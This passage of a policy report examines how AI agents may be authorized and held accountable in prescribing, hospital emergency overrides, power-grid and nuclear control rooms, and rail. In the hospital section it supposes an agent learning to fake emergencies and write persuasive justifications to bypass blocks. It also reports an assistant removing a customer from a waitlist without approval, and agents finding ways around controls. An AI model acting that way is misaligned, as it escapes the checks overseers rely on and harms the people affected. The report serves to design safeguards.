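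In its memorandum, the state accepted much of the clinical argument. A pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, whereas a full health record also contains blood tests, new diagnoses and notes of drugs that a specialist has stopped. The state conceded that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit.

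It gave three reasons. First, the list of drugs already excludes those for which records matter most. Second, telehealth companies, pharmacists and busy clinics also renew prescriptions with little information, so a strict requirement would hold the AI to a higher standard than them. Third, the pilot should produce data on how safe AI renewals are and on what stops patients from sharing their records. The memorandum also warns that a strict requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. Missing their medicine can harm these people, and the memorandum cites an estimate that not taking prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

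The claim about the list is the weak point. The list included blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, but the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have recent laboratory results before renewing either.

Outside security testers found a different problem, potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office replied that harm to typical users was unlikely and that hard stops prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. The first point doesn't address the finding, since the testers were imitating atypical users. The second is stronger, because a fixed list of permitted drugs, enforced outside the model, applies however cleverly someone argues with the chatbot. Patients could still obtain a listed drug by lying about their health,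 as they can with a doctor.

### Where the permission comes from

An AI that prescribes could draw its permission from four places, and each establishes something different.

| Source | Who gives it | What it establishes | Position in the Doctronic pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | State licensing authority | A named person has the required training and answers for their conduct | The doctor named on the renewal has one; the AI does not |
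| State waiver | AI office and licensing division | The state will not enforce certain rules for a limited time | Signed in October 2025 for 12 months |
| Federal device clearance | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A product has passed federal review for a stated use | The FDA had authorized no AI chatbot by July 2026 |
| Patient consent | The patient | The patient accepts the service after learning that it uses AI | Required |

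Patient consent cannot be enough, because prescription rules exist to stop patients from authorizing certain drugs for themselves. The office has statutory power to grant the waiver, but the waiver suspends the rule that prescribers must be qualified and puts no equivalent test in its place. Medical Economics (2026) reports that officials saw a company study in which the AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. That study tested diagnosis and treatment, not renewals. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

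A state waiver also does not change federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, and whether an AI can prescribe at all. The same questions arise for Doctronic, which considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, so a challenge is less likely for now, but the legal questions remain open.

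Federal law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law". The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let an AI count as a practitioner if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Utah's waiver might meet the first condition, but Doctronic has shown no sign of meeting the second. In July 2026 Perrone reported that federal and state laws still limited prescribing to licensed professionals. The bill lapses unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

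Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license medical AI services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute. Utah is considering several permanent arrangements, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*. In one, an AI would work under a doctor's supervision. In another, it would receive something like a doctor's licence, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement by the licensing division. The licensing option would at least require the AI to pass a test, but losing its licence would not affect the AI the way losing a career affects a doctor.

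The federal government is also funding ADVOCATE, a programme of the health research agency ARPA-H that aims to develop an AI agent to manage heart disease and get FDA authorization for it. If it succeeds, the programme would produce evidence about one product for a defined use, which neither a waiver nor a doctor's licence provides.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Suppose a patient takes apixaban, one of the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, and their kidneys have weakened since the last prescription. The blood test showing this is in a hospital's records, but the pharmacy network shows only that the patient collected the tablets on time. The patient has noticed nothing. The AI renews the drug for 90 days without recent laboratory results, and the patient has a serious bleed.

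Doctronic is the most obvious party to hold liable. The agreement makes it fully responsible for operating the system and preserves the patient's right to sue. However, Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for renewals. The office's FAQ now says that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

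A court would still have to choose a standard, such as whether the AI did what a careful doctor would have done or whether the software was a defective product. The law professor Michelle Mello, in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, says courts have not worked out liability, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to. The patient may also find evidence hard to get, because the agreement excuses the AI from a telehealth provider's duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic promised to log every decision, but the patient may need a lawsuit to see the log.

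The insurer would pay some or all of the damages without having to explain the decision. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. Utah also lets companies in its pilots insure themselves, in which case a patient's compensation depends on how much money the company has. An insurer could make the system safer by requiring precautions as a condition of coverage, but its purpose would be to limit its own losses.

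Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, which the FAQ describes as having "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber on a renewal and has no contact with the patient. A doctor who reviews a renewal before it goes out arguably does more than that, so the exemption may make little difference in the first phase. Once prior review stops, doctors' names will appear on prescriptions they have never seen, and the division will have agreed not to discipline them over those prescriptions. The patient could still sue the doctor, but negligence is hard to prove when somebody else's software made the decision. Under Part 1311, by contrast, the prescriber named on the prescription has signed it and can lose their registration for misconduct.

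The doctor who first prescribed apixaban may not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their regular doctors, although the renewal does appear in Surescripts. The pharmacist knows that the prescription came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. But the law firm Quarles, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, lists as an open question how the pharmacist's responsibility applies to an AI's decision. A pharmacist without the patient's kidney results would have had little reason to object anyway.

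The state made the renewal possible but has the least to lose. Doctronic agreed to protect the office and the licensing division against claims arising from the pilot. The two state bodies' accountability is mainly political, through the office's required annual report to the legislature. The medical board can also question the office but cannot stop the pilot.

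## Emergency overrides in hospitals

In a hospital, an authorization check that fails closed can lead to a patient's death. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in the emergency department at 3 a.m., and the only list of the patient's allergies is in a psychiatric clinic's records. Only the clinic's staff can open them, and nobody there answers the phone. Denying the emergency doctor access protects the patient's privacy, but the doctor may then give a drug to which the patient is severely allergic.

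Hospitals provide overrides, which are approved ways to bypass a check. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) gives the usual justification, which is that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules and that in a crisis the need for information outweighs privacy.

### How an override works

Emergency access to records is known as "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. US law requires it in outline. The security rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health privacy, obliges hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic records in an emergency, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical safeguards* (2009). The hospital designs the procedure, which typically has four steps:

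1. The system refuses an ordinary request, and the doctor declares an emergency and gives a reason.
2. The system opens the record, often for a limited time.
3. It logs who opened what and why, and may alert a privacy officer.
4. Somebody later reviews whether the access was justified.

The first three steps do not stop a person who lies. The override replaces a prior check with later accountability, so it deters misuse only if staff expect the review to happen.

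Automated drug cabinets have a similar override. A cabinet on a ward normally releases a drug after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. An override releases it before that review, for cases in which the delay would harm the patient. A wrongly opened record exposes private information, but with a cabinet override the patient may already have received the wrong drug by the time anyone reviews it.

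### How exceptions become routine

The best-known evidence on break-glass access comes from Norway. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. No one could realistically search the log for misuse, because it was huge and most of the reasons in it were either chosen from a preset list or too vague to test.

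Eight years later, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, found much the same weakness in the reviews. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* draws on tests that auditors observed in 16 departments of four large hospital trusts in April and May 2014. Staff complained that the preset reasons did not fit their work. The systems also accepted any word or single character as a reason. None of the trusts systematically checked its logs on its own initiative, and most of the few checks they made were at patients' request. The auditors concluded that a trust would discover snooping almost by chance.

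The audit also helps explain why exceptions become common. The trusts had two kinds. One, for real emergencies, was not in use at two of the four trusts. The other let staff open the records of patients who had not yet been admitted, were on another ward or had already gone home. Staff predictably need such records every day, so many of the exceptions were probably ordinary work that the normal rules did not cover. At one trust, using this second kind of exception once opened the record to other employees for 24 hours.

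Broader normal access would reduce the number of exceptions, but the auditors found that staff could already see more than their work required. An alternative is to base access on a decision to treat a particular patient, which the Norwegian health sector's *Fact sheet 14* calls decision-based access control. A master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, compared this with role-based access in a simulated hospital. Under the role-based rules, a large hospital could not feasibly review every exception, and reviewing even a few per cent was a very large job. Decision-based access would probably help, although the result comes from a fictional setting.

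### The Vanderbilt case

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, was waiting for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. What followed appears in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), the report of a federal hospital inspection:

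| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | The system receives an order for Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam |
| 2:49 p.m. | A pharmacist verifies the order |
| 2:59 p.m. | A nurse uses an override to take vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call the emergency team to the patient |

The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, could not find Versed under the patient's name. She switched to the override, which unlocked many more drugs, and typed "VE". The cabinet searched by generic name, so it offered vecuronium. A red box warned that overrides were for urgent orders. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, Vaught was talking to a trainee about another task as she typed, and she chose the first drug on the list.

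The vial's cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". Vaught read the instructions on the back for dissolving the powder but did not check the name again. She gave the injection and left, and Murphey died the next day.

Vaught used the override ten minutes after the right drug had been authorized. She needed access only to that order, but the override let her withdraw a drug without matching it to any order. Radiology lacked the barcode scanners used elsewhere to check a drug against the patient's orders at the bedside, so no later check compared the two.

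The cabinet had recorded the override to the minute, but Vanderbilt did not report the error to state or federal regulators as the law required, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. It fired Vaught and told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. An anonymous tip months later led to the inspection. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult.

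### Who was to blame

The district attorney's office told reporters that the nurse's override of the cabinet's safeguards was central to the charge of reckless homicide, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Vanderbilt also attributed the error to a staff member who had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms", in a statement printed in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*.

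The defence argued that overrides were normal. Vaught told the nursing board that nurses used them every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that the hospital had told them to because a new records system was delaying the cabinets. Another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, confirmed the delays. *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which collects reports of drug errors, adds that various nurses had used overrides to get almost two dozen drugs for Murphey in the days before she died. Other hospitals had reported the same mistake, including cases in which nurses typed "VE" for Versed and took vecuronium.

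The defence has the better argument about the override. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and a nurse is unlikely to see a serious risk in something that colleagues have done about 20 times for the same patient. But routine overrides do not explain why Vaught failed to read the name on the vial. The verdict fits this distinction, since criminal negligence requires only that a person should have been aware of the risk. ISMP would reply that people who expect to see one drug often overlook a label for another, and that it published advice in 2016 on preventing such errors with paralysing drugs.

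*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had limited control. Elish named the *moral crumple zone* after the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, because blaming the nearest human protects the technology. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whom early news reports blamed for the 1979 accident even though their instruments had misled them.

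Vaught fits the description only in part, because she held the vial and could have read it. She deserved some blame for that, but she did not decide how the cabinet searched for drugs, what an override unlocked or where the hospital installed scanners. She still received nearly all the punishment. A police investigator testified that state health officials had concluded that Vanderbilt bore "a heavy burden of responsibility". The officials imposed no penalty on the hospital, though federal inspectors required it to file a plan of correction.

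Vanderbilt's changes show that a hospital can allow overrides for some drugs and not others. In March 2018 it stopped allowing them for vecuronium but kept them for rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because a working group judged that being unable to get rocuronium in an emergency was the greater danger. The inspectors still found too few safeguards on overrides for high-risk drugs. Vanderbilt then changed the cabinets so that staff had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any paralysing drug.

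### Whether an AI agent may use an override

HIPAA's security rule lets hospitals grant access to "persons or software programs" (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*), so an AI agent can have its own access rights. The rule does not specify who may invoke the emergency procedure.

*The Missing Layer* (2026) includes a sample specification for an agent that suggests doses but has no override. If a drug conflicts with the patient's allergies or other medicines, the system blocks the suggestion and sends the case to a high-priority queue. That works for a routine dose, but in an emergency the suggestion stays blocked if nobody is watching the queue.

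*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, argues that a patient or clinician must always be able to override an agent by having a human review its output before anyone acts on it, and that hospitals should verify this before they buy the system. Under that principle, an agent could not release a drug on its own authority, because the drug might reach the patient before anyone could ask for a review. This would burden clinics that have no clinician available to do the reviewing.

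There are other reasons to keep overrides away from agents. Later review may deter a nurse from inventing an emergency, but not an agent. An agent that retries when blocked may also learn that declaring an emergency works, and then do so whenever a rule blocks its task. The typed reason, already weak in the Norwegian hospitals, would become almost useless, since a language model can write a convincing justification for any request.

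*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its break-glass procedure uses verified evidence about the patient's condition to determine whether there is an emergency and how much of the record to disclose. An agent could not gain access just by claiming an emergency. But vital signs can show that a patient has collapsed without showing which part of the record will help. The limit on disclosure must also apply before the agent retrieves anything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that filtering afterwards is too late, because the agent has already seen the data.

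The case for letting an agent bypass a check is strongest when the agent only needs to read data. A hospital could decide in advance that an agent may open the allergy list of any patient whose monitors show a loss of consciousness, and alert the doctor on duty when it does. This would be a delegation with a defined scope rather than an override, and an enforcement point could test it like any other delegation. Røstad and Edsberg similarly used the informative reasons in their log to identify needs that the ordinary rules should cover. For drugs and changes of treatment, the agent could gather the evidence and request an override, and a clinician would decide whether to invoke it.

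How soon someone must review an override depends on how quickly it can do harm. At Vanderbilt, 30 minutes passed between the override and the emergency call, so a weekly review could have helped only later patients. An override for a dangerous drug needs a second person to confirm the drug before the injection, or at least an alert that reaches someone within minutes. Same-day review may be soon enough for access to records, and it is achievable. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a 2018 trial in which a large medical centre detected employees opening records without permission and emailed 219 of them that night.

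The reviewer should not belong to the ward that benefits from the override or to the company that supplies the agent. Overrides must also be few enough for people to review, so hospitals should cap how many an agent may request in a shift and treat a rising count as a sign of a fault in the normal rules. These proposals still need testing on wards. *ClinGuard* (2026), a rule-based system for supervising clinical agents, has run on past hospital records but not in live care.

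Requiring a clinician to invoke the override creates its own moral crumple zone. If the drug is wrong, a nurse who had ten seconds to approve the agent's request could be blamed as the nearest human. To judge the nurse fairly, a tribunal would need a record of what the agent displayed, how long the nurse had to decide, how many similar requests had come that day, and who put the drug on the override list.

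## Control rooms of power grids and nuclear plants

In an emergency on a North American power grid, one control room can order another to cut off thousands of customers, and the second must normally obey within minutes. At US nuclear plants, only licensed people may legally operate the reactor's controls. Both industries also use automatic equipment that acts before any person could react. This seems to offer a precedent for AI agents that act without approval.

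### Who may give orders on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees this work in the United States. Each region has a reliability coordinator that monitors the grid there and has the highest authority over its operation. Below the coordinator, transmission operators control the high-voltage lines, and distribution providers run the local networks that reach homes.

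NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires every post that controls the grid in real time to have an operator with a valid NERC certificate. People without one may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that post, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for the work. The standard does not mention AI agents, but if a utility treated an agent like an uncertified trainee, the certified operator would presumably be responsible for what it did.

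NERC calls a command to change or preserve the state of the grid an "Operating Instruction". NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires the recipient to comply unless the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A recipient that cannot comply must tell the issuer. According to a NERC filing, the same exceptions apply to a reliability coordinator's orders. A recipient may not refuse an order just because it thinks the order is mistaken.

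Operators give many urgent orders by phone, so NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* requires the recipient to repeat the order, though not necessarily word for word, and the issuer to either confirm the repetition or give the order again. In April 2015, FERC approved this procedure, known as three-part communication, in *Communications Reliability Standards*. During an emergency, leaving out the repetition even once violates the standard. British Columbia's version requires companies to keep voice recordings for at least 90 days as evidence.

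A correct read-back proves that the listener heard the order, but not that the caller had the right to give it. SnoPUD's *Communications*, the switching rules of a utility in Washington State, separately requires the system operator and the employee in charge of the switch to speak directly, and to confirm each other's identity first.

### How one order reached the breakers in New Orleans

New Orleans lies in a load pocket, an area with few lines to bring in power from elsewhere. On Sunday 25 May 2025, one of the four major lines into it was still out of service after a tornado in March. Four generating units in the region were down for planned maintenance and eight more had gone down unexpectedly, according to *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to Louisiana's utility regulators by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), the area's reliability coordinator.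 *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), by Entergy, the utility that carried out most of the order to cut power to customers, gives the fullest timeline.

Entergy had foreseen a bottleneck and proposed rerouting power around it. MISO agreed on 22 May, and at 12:56 p.m. on the day of the emergency it told Entergy that the plan "relieves the constraint entirely". At 3:59 p.m. MISO phoned to declare an emergency. It had found in a study that losing one more line could start a cascade of blackouts, and it believed NERC's standards gave it 30 minutes to remove the danger.

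At 4:20 p.m. MISO phoned Entergy's transmission control centre in Jackson, Mississippi, with an order to "shed 500 MWs of load in the Slidell and New Orleans areas". Entergy's models still showed rerouting would work. Its operators called back at 4:25 and learned that MISO's models, which covered more of the grid, now showed it would not.

The Jackson centre passed the order on verbatim to Entergy's distribution control centre, which normally decides which customers to cut off. Entergy understood NERC's rules to require the verbatim wording. Staff at the distribution centre replied that Slidell belonged to another company, Cleco, and that their load-shedding tool did not include 500 MW of load. They started cutting what they could at 4:33 but had cut only 75 MW by 4:39, so the Jackson operators told them to stop and began opening breakers on the transmission lines themselves. At 4:53 the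 overload fell below MISO's emergency threshold.

Entergy had cut 458 MW in all. Nearly 100,000 people in the region lost power, according to The Center Square's *MISO addresses New Orleans outage, defends decision*. Entergy restored its last customers at 10:41 p.m.

Taking the decision away from the distribution centre removed a safeguard for critical customers. Every year Entergy ranks its local circuits by how much public safety depends on the customers they serve, so that the distribution centre can cut critical customers last. A transmission breaker cuts off everyone behind it. The Jackson operators did not use the ranking when they chose lines that would relieve the overload most, carried enough power and would not make the problem worse.

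Certified operators gave and received the order, but it named no breakers or substations. Entergy's staff were also unsure whether they could question a vague instruction, although NERC's drafting team had explained that nothing stops a recipient from questioning an order after reading it back.

Entergy and MISO explained the event differently. In *A message to customers in South Louisiana*, Entergy conceded that the outage had not gone satisfactorily. Three months later, it concluded in a report that its staff had acted reasonably and would take the same steps again. It attributed much of the trouble to MISO's short notice and vague wording. MISO told the regulators that it had followed its procedures. It also had to defend itself before the New Orleans City Council, and The Hayride reported in *Louisiana utility regulators to subpoena MISO officials about load shedding* that the state's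 regulators would compel MISO officials to testify.

The times the two companies recorded for the order are within a minute of each other, so these forums could reconstruct the sequence of events. They could not decide as easily whether Entergy had broken a rule. Entergy took 33 minutes, but it argues that the 30-minute limit did not apply because MISO had identified the danger on the spot, using a method that no other coordinator uses, and had not told Entergy when the 30 minutes began.

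### What an AI agent could take from the read-back

An order can be vague even if a digest, as described earlier, shows that nobody has altered it. If an agent in Jackson had read the order back as a list of the breakers it intended to operate, with the megawatts behind each, MISO could have compared that list with what it meant. Both sides would have seen immediately that the order named no equipment and that part of the area belonged to Cleco. The enforcement point could then have let the agent operate only the breakers on the confirmed list.

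The duty to obey is harder to transfer to an agent. Entergy's models showed no reason to cut anyone off, so an agent that relied on them might have refused. The rule doesn't allow refusal on that ground because the coordinator can see more of the grid. An agent should query the order once and then comply. But someone who can forge a valid-looking order could exploit an agent that obeys all of them, so the agent needs stronger proof of the caller's identity than a familiar voice. Railways handle this by having machines test each permission.

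### Who may operate a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate US reactors as well as the plants. Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which sets conditions for conventional plants, allows only licensed operators and senior operators to manipulate the controls. The regulations define controls as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity (the tendency of the nuclear reaction to speed up or slow down). Staff may operate other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. This rule would still apply to an AI agent that adjusted the steam supply without moving the control rods.

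The same section contains an emergency override. A plant may depart from its licence conditions if this is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. At minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. If the departure breaks the technical specifications, which are the detailed operating limits in the licence, the plant must tell the NRC within an hour. These conditions are much narrower than those for the drug-cabinet override at Vanderbilt. An agent could help the senior operator by searching the procedures for a permitted action that the staff had missed, which might make the departure unnecessary.

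### What newer rules allow for automated reactors

Some advanced reactors can now follow a different, optional set of rules, Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Part 53 creates a category called self-reliant-mitigation facilities. The law firm Perkins Coie says these plants must meet the safety criteria by design, without relying on human action to deal with an accident.

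Such a plant can use "generally licensed" operators, whom the NRC does not license individually. Under the eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone the plant employs in a job that may involve using the controls holds the licence, as long as they observe the licence's restrictions. The company must ensure that these operators are competent. For instance, they must understand the reactor's data and comply with limits on radioactive releases, according to CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*.

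Part 53 therefore lowers the qualifications required of the person at the controls but does not hand the controls to software. Under the rules in the eCFR, the plant may still let only a licensed operator of some kind manipulate them. Trainees are exempt only while a licensed person is present and directing them, according to CustomsMobile's *General exemptions*.

The rules also allow for automation, which the eCFR defines broadly as a device or system that performs all or part of a task. An AI agent that raised and lowered the reactor's power might count as automation, which the NRC could examine as part of the plant's design, or as an unlicensed operator. Treating it as automation suits software whose behaviour the designers have fixed. It suits an agent that works out its own steps less well, because the NRC would be approving a design without knowing what the agent would do.

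The NRC relaxed operator licensing because these reactors are supposed to stay safe even if nobody does anything, so it did not need to assume that a machine would choose well. A designer of agents could apply the same principle by reducing the approvals an agent needs wherever the surrounding equipment makes its worst possible action harmless. The relaxed licensing may spread to older plants, since the NRC has also proposed aligning its existing rules with Part 53, according to Power Magazine.

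### Do protection relays show that machines can act alone?

Some protective equipment in power grids and nuclear plants acts without a person approving the action at the time. A protection relay monitors the current and voltage on a power line. If a tree falls across the line and causes a short circuit, the relay signals a breaker to open, usually within a few hundredths of a second. Other relays cut off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency drops below a set level, because falling frequency means that demand exceeds supply. Similar equipment in nuclear plants shuts down the reactor when a measurement crosses a limit.

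A fast action that harms others does not always need a person's approval. A frequency relay can cut off as many people as MISO's order did without anyone approving it, and engineers regard it as essential. The absence of a human at the moment of action is therefore not a sufficient reason to object to AI agents in control rooms.

But people made the relay's decision in advance. An engineer sets the measurement, the threshold and the action, and the utility approves all three before it connects the device. In the earlier terms for AI agents, this delegation is so narrow that the runtime check only compares one number with another. If the relay cuts off a hospital, an investigator can find the setting and ask who approved it.

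More elaborate automatic systems work the same way. A Remedial Action Scheme detects a particular condition on the grid and carries out a planned response, such as disconnecting a generator. NERC's rules require the reliability coordinator to review a scheme before the utility puts it into service, and the transmission standard requires operators to monitor its status. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses its action, and often the information it considers, after the problem has appeared, so nobody can have approved those choices in advance.

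Preset rules can also do great harm. In the August 2003 blackout, a relay in Ohio disconnected a line that was overloaded but had no short circuit. The relay worked as its engineers had set it, and the failure spread until about 50 million people lost power. Afterwards, NERC had utilities across the continent review the settings of similar relays. If an AI agent makes a comparable mistake, there may be no setting to correct, and nobody can be sure that retraining has removed the cause.

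A utility could combine the two by giving an agent a list of approved responses, each with its own conditions. The agent would choose a response, and the enforcement point would test its conditions as a relay does. This would limit the worst outcome to what the list allows, provided that the utility also capped the cumulative load the agent could disconnect.

Such an agent would still be of little use in an event that nobody had planned for, like the one in New Orleans. Entergy had no prepared response because nobody had defined an emergency limit for its lines in advance. This is the best argument for an agent that can devise its own plan, but a weak one for letting the agent act alone, because 13 minutes passed between MISO's order and the first cut. In that time, an agent could have listed local circuits to cut, with critical customers last, and still left a certified operator several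 minutes to check the list. In events too fast for human approval, the agent would have to show that it does better than a preset rule.

### The joint principles of December 2025

Nine agencies from seven countries have advised operators on these choices in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents because they are harder to make safe than rule-based automation, which includes some safety systems.

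The agencies accept some uses of learned models with equipment. Some controllers already run small, pre-trained models that detect faults or help keep a process in a safe state. The agencies are much stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A language model can invent a plausible reading or explanation, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input may produce different outputs. A single test of a language model in a given situation is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave next time than a single test of a relay.

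The agencies use "safety" to mean physical safety, such as preventing the release of a dangerous chemical. A utility could read their advice as either covering or excluding an order to cut power to New Orleans. That order was meant to keep the grid running, but losing power can endanger a patient who depends on a machine at home.

For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies advise keeping a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also want systems to fall back on conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly. Manual control assumes staff can still do the job by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode that skill. Logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so an investigator can tell whether an operator or an agent changed a setting.

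### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries published in May 2026, gives more general advice. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems.

Several of their technical recommendations describe runtime authorization without using the term. A central service should verify an agent's identity and permission on every request, since an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup. A person must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. An agent may not change its own privileges, and it may not pass on authority without an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

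The agencies list accountability as a separate category of risk. An agent may create sub-agents or delegate tasks in ways its operators cannot see, and the same prompt may lead to different actions on different days. Records of long chains of reasoning are large and repetitive, so the important parts are hard to find. In one of the agencies' examples, several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each handled a small part of the job and the logs are scattered among them, so nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error, which is Bovens's problem of many hands in a group that includes software.

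Their remedies include keeping a single log of all exchanges between agents, barring agents from altering logs, and setting policies that state who is legally accountable. They also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and adding a human for the riskiest ones. Agreement is a weaker safeguard if the agents all run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

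### Has practice overtaken the advice?

The agencies write in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", which are not low-risk tasks. Much of the document explains how to control agents that take high-impact actions. An operator might reasonably conclude that the agencies do not expect everyone to follow their main recommendation.

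They answer that the limit is temporary. Until security practices, tests and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility ahead of efficiency. Better models alone are not enough to lift the limit, because a more capable agent can also find more ways around a control, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice in August after a much smaller incident. It reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. In a control room, the equivalent would be an agent that relieved an overloaded line by disconnecting customers without approval.

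The December principles are expressly voluntary and the May guidance consists of recommendations, so neither binds utilities. NERC, however, can enforce its rule that certified operators fill the real-time posts. In North American control rooms, that rule is a stronger barrier to an agent acting alone than either document, and it applies however the task is classified.

The stronger criticism of the advice is that it is too strict about assistance. Taken literally, "non-sensitive" would rule out the agent that listed circuits for an operator in New Orleans, because a map of critical customers and the breakers that serve them is highly sensitive. The December principles suggest a way to reduce the risk. A utility can copy the necessary data out of the control network and run the AI outside it, with no standing connection back in. The agent could then propose a list but could not open a breaker,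 and an operator would have to read the list and give the order.

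## Train movement authorities: permission checked by machine

Railways use a more flexible automatic check than a protection relay, which can apply the same threshold for years. Each train receives a new permission for each stretch of track. Under the **European Train Control System** (ETCS), a train may go only as far as a control centre has authorized, and an onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver is about to exceed that limit. ETCS is part of a wider EU standard that became mandatory for new high-speed lines in 2002. Coverage ranges from the whole network in Belgium and Luxembourg to less than 1 per cent in Germany (Darowski, Peters and Lautenschlager, 2026, *Systematic Cybersecurity Risk Analysis of European Rail Traffic Management System*).

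The permission is a **movement authority**. ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023), from the EU's railway agency, defines it as permission "to run to a specific location within the constraints of the infrastructure". In level 2 of ETCS, which relies on continuous radio contact, a train gets its authority as follows:

1. *Position.* The train measures how far it has travelled since the last balise, a transponder fixed to the track, and reports its position by radio. If an expected balise does not appear, the onboard computer can brake.
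2. *Route.* A signaller requests a route. The interlocking, which controls the points, accepts it only if it does not conflict with another train's route, then locks it.
3. *Authority.* A computer called the radio block centre works out where the authority ends and which speed limits apply on the way. It can also put a time limit on sections of the route.
4. *Authentication.* The radio message carries a 64-bit code made with a secret key, which lets the train verify the sender and detect any alteration.
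5. *Enforcement.* The onboard computer calculates several times a second how far the train needs to stop, and brakes if the driver does not.
6. *Renewal.* As the track ahead clears, the radio block centre extends the authority.

### A train at 160 km/h

Suppose a passenger train passes kilometre 20 at 160 km/h with authority to run to kilometre 25. A three-coach train on a gentle downhill slope needs 2,107 metres to stop, measured from the first signal to the driver, according to ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020).

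| Kilometre | What happens if the authority is not extended |
|---|---|
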